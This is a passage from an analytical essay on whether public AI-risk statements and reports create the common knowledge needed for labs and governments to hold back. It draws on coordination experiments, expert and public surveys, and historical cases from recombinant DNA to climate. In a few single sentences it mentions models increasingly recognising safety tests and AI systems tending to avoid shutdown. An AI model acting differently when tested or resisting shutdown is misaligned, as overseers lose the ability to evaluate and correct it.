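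The two reports reached similar conclusions, but not independently. Bengio led both, and two senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sat on the UN panel. The panel also cited the safety report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. The UN report shows that 40 experts from every region could accept much of the earlier assessment, but it adds less new evidence about AI than a separate inquiry would.

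### Danger or disagreement

The five questions about what a document can make common knowledge get mixed answers for the 2026 safety report.

- **What did its authors assert?** They asserted far more than the signatories of any declaration, including that AI capabilities were rising and that safeguards had significant limitations. They did not assert that a catastrophe was likely.
- **Who stands behind it?** Bengio does, as the person responsible for the text. The governments and companies involved have only helped with it.
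- **Who is missing?** The US government is, and so is every Chinese AI company, since none appears among the industry reviewers. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers.
- **Who can everyone presume has seen it?** AI policy officials and safety staff at the companies that reviewed it can presume this of one another. They can't presume that ministers or chief executives have read more than a summary.
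- **Did anyone state what they would do?** No. The report describes companies' existing safety frameworks, but nobody used it to make a promise.

A critic could conclude from this that the report made disagreement about the danger common knowledge, rather than the danger itself. On loss of control, this criticism is partly fair. Suppose that Lab A in the earlier two-lab example puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4, and reads in an authoritative report that some experts think loss of control is likely and others think it implausible. If A thinks Lab B is equally likely to agree with either camp, it can be at most 50% sure that B will hold back. A needs to be 71% sure to hold back itself, so it races. An equally authoritative report showing that experts agreed on 0.4 would have removed much of A's doubt about B.

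That disagreement predates the report. Hinton and Yann LeCun had contradicted each other in public for years, and anyone at a frontier lab knew it. The report also showed that people who disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control can still agree that safety tests are becoming less reliable, or that companies could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. The contributors included both signatories and critics of the extinction statement. Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against treating extinction as an urgent priority, was a senior adviser alongside Hinton. If both camps regard the report as a fair account of the evidence, a company can no longer easily dismiss its more modest findings as the opinion of one side.

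The report's defenders can also reply that policymakers need an agreed account of where experts disagree. From it, a minister can learn which questions are settled, which are open, and what research might settle them, whereas a false consensus would lose credibility as soon as a well-known expert contradicted it. According to China Daily, Clare told reporters that policymakers should make it a priority to better understand a "potentially quite wild situation", whatever their policy views. Bengio advised preparing for every plausible scenario. A government can do that without knowing which one is right, just as people insure a house without knowing whether it will be damaged.

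This reply is convincing for a government deciding what to require of companies on its own territory. A ministry that knows experts are divided over a catastrophic risk has reason enough to demand tests and incident reports. The reply is less convincing for rival companies or governments that each want to know whether the other will slow down. They need to know how worried the other side is, and a summary of expert opinion doesn't show that.

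### Who reads it

The clearest evidence that people use the report is that other experts, those on the United Nations panel, relied on it for claims about safety testing, open models and the limits of current regulation. The legal blog Inside Privacy summarised the 2026 edition, and China Daily, a state newspaper, covered it. This suggests the report has a specialist audience in several countries, including China.

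There is much weaker evidence that the report influenced governments acting together. The UK government published the first edition before the Paris summit. The second came out on 3 February 2026, and Narayan wrote in his foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase it. Neither summit's text mentioned catastrophe or loss of control. The New Delhi signatories included the UK, whose AI Security Institute had helped run the report's secretariat, and India, whose minister had used the report's opening pages to praise if-then commitments.

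## Experiments and surveys on shared belief

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement, but in a laboratory they can give some people a public announcement and others a private message, and compare what they do next. Most of the participants are students or online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results apply to AI companies and governments only as far as their situation resembles the game.

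### Whether common knowledge changes what people do

Psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a direct test in 2014. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes pairs of players, a butcher and a baker, who could work alone for a small but certain profit or try to earn more by making hot dogs and buns together.

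The researchers varied what each player knew about the gains from working together. Some players learned of the gains privately. Others had shared knowledge: they also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. The rest heard the information over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge. About 15% tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The rise from 50% to 85% is more striking than the rise from 15% to 50%, because players with shared knowledge already knew that their partners had the facts.

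The experiment was designed as an assurance game, in which a player whose partner cooperated did best by cooperating too. It therefore supports the claim that a public statement can help labs that are already in such a game, but it can't show whether they are in one. A player who worked alone also gained nothing at the partner's expense, whereas a lab that races alone might gain at the expense of other labs.

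Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, tested larger groups. Six people received 30 cents each and chose whether to give it all to a common pot or keep it. If enough gave, the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among all six; otherwise, the pot was lost. Some players knew that everyone had seen how many givers the group needed, while others knew the number but could not be sure that anyone else did.

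In the first experiment, with 2,252 people, 76% gave under common knowledge and 69% under private knowledge. In the second, with 1,859 people, the figures were 80% and 74%. Players with common knowledge expected more of the others to give, and once Deutchman took those expectations into account, the type of knowledge made no further difference. People who organise public warnings hope for this mechanism, in which each person acts because she expects others to.

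The effect was much smaller than in the hot dog game, perhaps because many people give in such games anyway. But even a small effect matters when everyone has to take part. In the first experiment, when all six people had to give, 78% did so under common knowledge and 65% under private knowledge. If six such people chose independently, all of them would give 23% of the time under common knowledge and 8% under private knowledge. Common knowledge would nearly triple the chance of success, but the group would still usually fail. The same reasoning applies to a pause that needs every leading AI company to join.

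A public document can have this effect only if people recognise it as public. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave 60 people stories about two characters and an event, such as a car crash outside a shared garden. They then asked whether one character could justifiably think "she knows that I know that she knows", extended to 18 layers. Of the participants, 63% said yes when the characters had witnessed the event together, compared with 23% when only one character knew that the other had witnessed it. In a second study, in which 57 people watched cartoons, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for one that each character had seen in secret.

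People can therefore infer common knowledge from a public event without working through each layer of "I know that you know", much as Lewis proposed. But about a fifth of participants also inferred common knowledge where there was none. Someone who follows AI closely could similarly assume, wrongly, that a rival on another continent has understood a warning. The samples were small, and the participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing at stake.

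### Whether a known danger produces restraint

The players in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) were trying to avoid a loss, rather than win something as in the experiments above. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, all six players risked losing whatever they had left. This risk was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

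A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €36 at a 10% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, while the groups facing lower risks generally failed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what people do when they don't know the threshold for a disaster. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, a disaster cost each member about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

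Half of the 40 groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 avoided the disaster. The other half knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. In 16 of those 20 groups, the students bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The remaining four groups cut its probability to between 80% and 93%, but it still occurred in all four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as the groups that knew the threshold but not whether they would lose €10, €20 or something in between all succeeded.

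The difference arises because uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, one more expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gets €0.20 for €1, although the ten students together gain €2.

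Barrett and Dannenberg ran a second version in 2014 in which they narrowed the range step by step. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the success rates. The middle column below shows the same calculation for each range.

| Chips needed | Benefit to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
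|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups started to succeed only when the buyer's own benefit exceeded the price of the chip. This happens when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, so scientists would have to locate a threshold very precisely before fear of crossing it led anyone to cooperate.

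The incentives also affected what the students promised and whether they kept their promises. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer. The students who didn't know the threshold also proposed higher targets for their groups, an average of about 166 chips rather than 150, but their groups then bought fewer than 80. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one student bought far less than promised.

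These results seriously weaken the hope that common knowledge of a danger is enough to prevent it. Every student knew that a disaster was possible and that the others knew it too. No declaration has achieved as much for AI. Yet no group avoided the disaster when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200.

AI resembles the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people could lose control of it, and experts disagree about whether that could happen at all. The Paris statement did not include the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped for, and models increasingly recognise the tests that might show how close the danger is. A lab deciding whether to train a larger model is therefore in much the same position as a student deciding whether to buy another chip. A lab that holds back is certain to lose something, and it lowers the risk everyone shares by a small,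 unknown amount.

AI companies have a harder problem than the students in some ways, because a lab can gain a lot by continuing and not everyone in the industry believes there is a threshold. Their problem is easier in other ways, because there are only a few leading labs, they can watch one another for years, and governments can punish those that cheat. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended changing the incentives, for example with trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a treaty, instead of relying on fear of disaster alone.

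Better information might also help, even if it comes late. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which 240 people, in groups of six, had to save enough to reach a threshold that averaged $120. When the threshold was known, 90% of groups saved that much, but when it was very uncertain, only 30% did. Some groups got a warning halfway through that placed the threshold within 10% of its average value, and 70% of these reached it. With a vaguer warning, to within 30%, only 40% did. Each condition had just ten groups, so even the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. But the pattern fits the earlier results, and it suggests that an expert report could encourage restraint more by narrowing down where the danger begins than by repeating that it exists.

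Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain groups still bought almost 80 chips per group, although purely self-interested players would be expected to buy none. In most of these groups the chips did not make disaster less likely, whereas a partial AI slowdown might at least give safety researchers more time.

### Whether news of expert agreement moves people

A statement signed by hundreds of experts tells the public what experts think. Climate researchers have tested messages of this kind. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, showed some of their 10,527 participants a message saying that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Others saw a longer version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis.

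The shorter message made people's beliefs about what scientists think more accurate, by 0.47 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the message would have a more accurate view than someone who hadn't about 63% of the time. The message had much less effect on what people believed about the climate itself (0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations) and on how worried they were (0.05, for which the equivalent figure would be 51%). It did not directly raise support for public action, and adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

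If the extinction statement worked like the climate messages, it would have taught many people that experts were worried, made them slightly more worried themselves, and done little to increase their support for policy. The effect could have been smaller, because climate scientists agree on a fact, while the signatories agreed only on a priority. It could also have been larger, because most people had heard much less about AI risk than about climate change, and the climate messages worked best on people who were new to them.

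The participants also read the climate message individually, so, like the voters in Iowa who took a campaign call, they did not learn who else had heard it. The experiment measured the effect of knowing what experts think, but did not test whether the same message has a greater effect when everyone hears it together.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. One experiment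 gave weak evidence that these headlines made people see the impact of present harms as smaller, but a larger experiment did not repeat that result.

This is good evidence against one of the main complaints about the extinction statement, that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI companies are already doing. Participants remained more worried about present harms throughout. But the complaint was also about legislators' time and research money, and a survey of the public can't show how those are divided. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also described dangers rather than listing worried experts, so the experiment tests the content of such a warning better than the effect of its signatures.

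Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students before and after a short reading. Some read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or another writer, and others read an ordinary news story about AI misuse. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 continued past the reading, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

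Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk by Nate Soares and a discussion in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards.

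Nearly all of the change came from people who had not read a great deal about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no control group, and people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Still, newcomers also changed their views most in the climate experiment. The heads of AI companies were not newcomers in May 2023, so the statement probably did little to change their own estimates of the danger. Any effect it had on them would have come from learning about one another.

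### What experts and the public believe

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 of them in 2023. As Kestin and Soares report, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

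Suppose the two labs in the earlier example took the researchers' median answer, 0.05, as p, the chance of catastrophe. If each lab would lose 20 in a catastrophe, mutual restraint is stable only when p is at least 0.3125. At 0.05, each lab would have to lose 125, more than 12 times the value of the whole market, for the labs to be in an assurance game. A leader who counts everyone's lives would put the loss from extinction far above that, but a company that cares only about its own profits can't lose more than it is worth. Making the median researcher's opinion common knowledge would therefore permit restraint only among leaders who care about more than their companies.

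Field's smaller survey shows how much experts can disagree about AI risk even when most of them accept a broad statement of concern. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Industry researchers and engineers, who are closest to building the systems, were the most likely to call the risks overstated, and safety researchers were by far the least likely.

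Many of the experts did not know the arguments for taking these risks seriously. Field found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being shut down. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue what people want. Those who knew the concepts better tended to be more worried. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

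Field's explanation may be partly right, but people who already worry about AI risk could also be more likely to read about it. A few minutes of reading barely changed anyone's mind, which counts a little against the explanation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Pollsters and researchers have asked members of the public whether they agree with the exact wording of the extinction statement. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. Kestin and Soares, who report both results, found 93% agreement in their audience before the talk and 96% after it. The three groups are too different to show a trend, but the poll of voters shows that most Americans already supported what the signatories were asking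 for, or came to support it within two months of its release.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that the few polls to repeat the same questions suggest that public concern about AI has grown in recent years. Over the same period, millions of people tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six months before the statement, and newspapers wrote about AI almost daily. It is difficult to tell whether a rise in concern between 2022 and 2024 came from the statement, since it could also have come from ChatGPT or the news coverage.

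Researchers' level of concern may have changed little. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent also put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. The questions and respondents were different, so the match is only suggestive, but it fits the organisers' account that the statement would reveal an existing concern.

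### What people think others believe

Testing that account would require measuring second-order beliefs. A survey could ask AI researchers how worried they were and what share of their colleagues they thought felt the same. If their guesses were too low before the statement of 30 May 2023, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety believed, and became more accurate afterward, the statement would be partly responsible.

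Field asked experts only for their own opinions. Kestin and Soares did not ask audience members what they thought the rest of the room believed, although they had all just attended the same public event. Hoes and Gilardi did not include such a question among the 19 outcomes they measured either. The three studies therefore leave the extinction statement's central claim untested. The 77% in Field's survey shows that general concern was common among respondents, but they might have guessed that figure correctly if asked.

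Deutchman's experiments included the missing question. Players estimated how many of the others would give, and in the second experiment they were paid for correct guesses. Their estimates predicted their own choices better than the type of knowledge they had been given did. The equivalent for AI would be to ask the leaders of each frontier lab, in confidence, how many of their rivals would join a pause, and to ask again after the next public warning.

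## Earlier public warnings about shared dangers

Students playing for a few euros are not much like governments or companies, so it helps to look at what happened after public warnings about real dangers. Scientists and governments have warned about recombinant DNA, gene editing, the ozone layer, nuclear war and the climate. Restraint followed only some of these warnings.

The game theory and the experiments suggest five conditions that should make restraint more likely:

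- The warning contains a specific request, so everyone knows what holding back means.
- Few actors have to hold back. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of one another, there is only a 37% chance that all of them will. With five laboratories, the chance is 99.5%.
- The actors can see whether the others comply.
- Holding back costs little.
- Anyone who breaks ranks pays a penalty.

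### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and copy the result in bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might help the viral DNA spread among bacteria in people.

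This short text, known as the Berg letter, had 11 signatories. They urged caution in experiments with animal DNA but did not ask for a halt to them. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They still ruled out a few experiments.

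Competition did not prevent the halt. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, described molecular biologists as highly competitive and anxious to keep their edge. But two of the signatories who asked for the halt, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique and were among those with the most to lose, which made their support more credible. The field was small and depended heavily on public grants, and a scientist who broke the moratorium in secret could not have published the results without admitting it.

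By Fredrickson's account, the scientists' warning led to about five years of recriminations, during which legislators drafted bills to govern laboratory research and opponents asked courts to forbid it. In his view, the scientists had put at risk the freedom their work depended on. A company leader could conclude from this that admitting a danger invites regulation, although people outside the laboratories had good reason to want a say.

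The danger also turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Berg (1995), writing with Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, noted that scientists had since done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The moratorium was still defensible, because nobody knew this in 1974 and it lasted only seven months. But it shows that people can coordinate just as well around a mistaken fear as a correct one.

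### Human gene editing

David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired an international summit on human gene editing in December 2015. The most contentious subject was germline editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that later generations can inherit. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organising committee called it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The committee said laboratory research on embryos could continue if nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

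The request was specific, but it had less visible support than its title suggested. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the organisers had not designed the summit to produce a consensus. Only the committee endorsed the text, so readers could not tell how many other participants agreed.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public. The organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, called the procedure irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) and wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They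 still opposed starting trials, but they were also telling ambitious researchers that the ban might be temporary.

The 2015 committee had no power to punish anyone, but in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

The 2015 statement may have had some effect, since He Jiankui is the only scientist known to have ignored it in its first three years. But this is weak evidence of restraint, because many countries already banned germline editing and most researchers had no plans to try it. One person with access to a fertility clinic was enough to defeat the committee's purpose. AI has a similar problem if a single lab can cause a catastrophe, as in the earlier two-lab example.

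### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Companies used these chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In March 1985, governments agreed to the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures". Unlike the AI declarations, the convention was a binding treaty, but it did not require anyone to make fewer CFCs.

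Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third or more. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required the main industrial countries to halve their use of the most important CFCs by 1999. Later agreements required a complete phase-out. By the 2020s, countries had eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controlled.

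The two treaties are useful to compare because they addressed the same danger only two and a half years apart. The governments already knew in Vienna that their counterparts were worried. By the time they met in Montreal, the ozone hole had made the danger more vivid, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had also endorsed international limits in 1986 and said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

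The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country far less than it would gain, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's estimate, the United States would have had a net gain even if it had made the cuts alone. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma and did not need to trust other governments much.

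The protocol penalized nonmembers to draw in countries with less to gain. Members had to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying some of their products that contained CFCs. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined, which helped make joining worthwhile for any country that expected most others to join, as in an assurance game. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do it.

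Cheating was also hard to hide for long. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. No comparable method can detect an AI training run from the other side of the world.

### Nuclear war

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ended their first meeting, in November 1985, by agreeing in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They also wrote that neither side would seek military superiority, and they called for early progress on halving their nuclear arms and on an interim deal covering intermediate-range missiles. They wanted both agreements to include ways of verifying compliance.

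In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors verify this. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The sentence probably did not produce the treaty on its own, because the two governments had agreed to hold arms talks ten months before they jointly issued it. Reagan had announced in January 1984 that he was ready to negotiate, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, and had been using the sentence in his own speeches since 1982. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and in February 1987 he removed a major obstacle by dropping his demand that any deal on these missiles include limits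 on American missile defence. The joint statement may still have helped, because each leader could now point to the other's public agreement that neither side could win a nuclear war.

Later leaders repeated the sentence but achieved much less. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes. The leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), which the White House circulated on 3 January. Seven weeks later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia.

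New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Donald Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The five states had held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament.

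On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump repeated the sentence at a meeting in Shenzhen. It appears in the last of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), after UN reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the text towards limiting arsenals.

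Three months earlier, Pentagon officials had previewed plans to give tactical nuclear weapons and limited nuclear strikes a larger role. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that the officials said their aim was deterrence, and that the new approach might weaken the case for a larger long-range arsenal. Still, a Chinese or Russian planner would learn more about American intentions from that guidance than from the repeated sentence.

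Defenders of the sentence can reply that the leaders promised never to fight a nuclear war, not to own fewer weapons, and that no such war has happened. But none happened in the 40 years between Nagasaki and the Geneva meeting either. The sentence preceded both the destruction of a whole class of missiles and the end of the last limits on long-range weapons, so other things must explain most of the difference between those outcomes.

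### Climate

Climate change suggests that common knowledge of a danger is not enough for restraint, even in what should be one of the easiest cases. The IPCC has published major assessments since 1990, and governments approve the summaries line by line. In 1995, the panel reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it considered that influence unequivocal. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024.

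Governments also negotiated climate agreements during those years. Their 1992 framework convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

Emissions might have risen even more without the IPCC's reports. The European Union now emits about a third less than in 1990, and government support helped make solar power cheap. Rising emissions don't prove that the reports had no effect, because nobody can observe a world without the IPCC. But thirty years of increasingly confident warnings did not produce enough restraint to stop the rise.

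Scientific agreement alone does not explain the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they could sell something else. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, and a country that gave them up would have paid the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone.

### How the AI documents compare

| Case | Specific request? | Few actors? | Visible compliance? | Low cost? | Penalties? | What followed |
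|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Yes | Fairly few | Mostly, through publication | Yes | Informal | A halt of about seven months, then rules |
| Gene-editing statement, 2015 | Yes | No | No | For most researchers | Only under national laws | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | No required cuts |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with substitutes | Yes, through trade | A nearly complete phase-out |
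| Reagan–Gorbachev statement, 1985 | Partly | Yes | Only after the 1987 treaty | Fairly low | The other side could rearm | Destruction of one class of missiles |
| Five-state nuclear statement, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No agreed cuts |
| Climate reports since 1990 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Rising emissions |

The extinction statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the International AI Safety Report met only one of the five conditions, and only because few companies can build frontier AI. None of the three contained a specific request to hold back. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see what it is training. A company that holds back may lose its place in the market, and none of the documents set a penalty for racing.

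The pause letter of March 2023 is a closer match for the Berg letter because it contained a specific request. The main difference was that Boyer and Cohen signed the Berg letter, asking colleagues to join them in stopping their own kind of work, while the heads of the leading AI labs did not sign the pause letter. The lab heads also had much more money at stake than the biologists of 1974.

These comparisons can't show which condition matters most. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, but the table has only seven rows, several about the same danger. Many entries are matters of judgement, and conditions that fit are easy to find when the outcomes are already known. The Montreal Protocol is a treaty with limits and penalties, so its success is better evidence about the effect of enforcement than about the effect of warnings.

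There are few better cases to add. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for examples of private actors restraining themselves with little government involvement and found few. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the issues. People also remember Asilomar because it worked. They are less likely to remember warnings that researchers ignored, so any list drawn from memory will make warnings look more effective than they are.

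A declaration can also record a decision its signatories have already made. In 1971, the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg to object to a planned experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed it, three years before he asked anyone else to do the same. DuPont backed limits on CFCs a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Reagan turned to negotiation before he met Gorbachev.

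The Berg letter is still the warning most likely to have changed what people did. Berg and his co-signatories wrote that several groups were planning to combine DNA from new viral, animal and bacterial sources. At least some of those scientists probably changed their plans when the letter appeared, although no law or treaty forced them to.

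## What companies and governments did from 2023 to mid-2026

Within a year of the Berg letter, biologists had halted some experiments, met, and written rules for the rest. In the three years after the extinction statement, AI companies wrote many safety procedures but delayed very little. Governments set up institutes to test AI and passed a few laws, but in 2025 the US government abandoned much of what it had started.

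### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also label AI-generated images and sound, report on significant new models, study harms to society, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

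The companies did not commit to restraint in any of the eight commitments, and in the last they promised to build more AI. Fortune (2023) noted that they also didn't say who would check whether they kept their commitments.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further by making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

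Rival companies made this promise of restraint together in public. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio welcoming the companies' commitment to halt models that presented extreme risks.

But each company would choose its own thresholds, decide whether a model had crossed them, and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. A company that set its thresholds high enough could keep its commitments without ever pausing. A lab in an assurance game needs to know when its rivals will stop, but it could learn from the Seoul text only that they would stop at some threshold.

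### Whether they kept the promises

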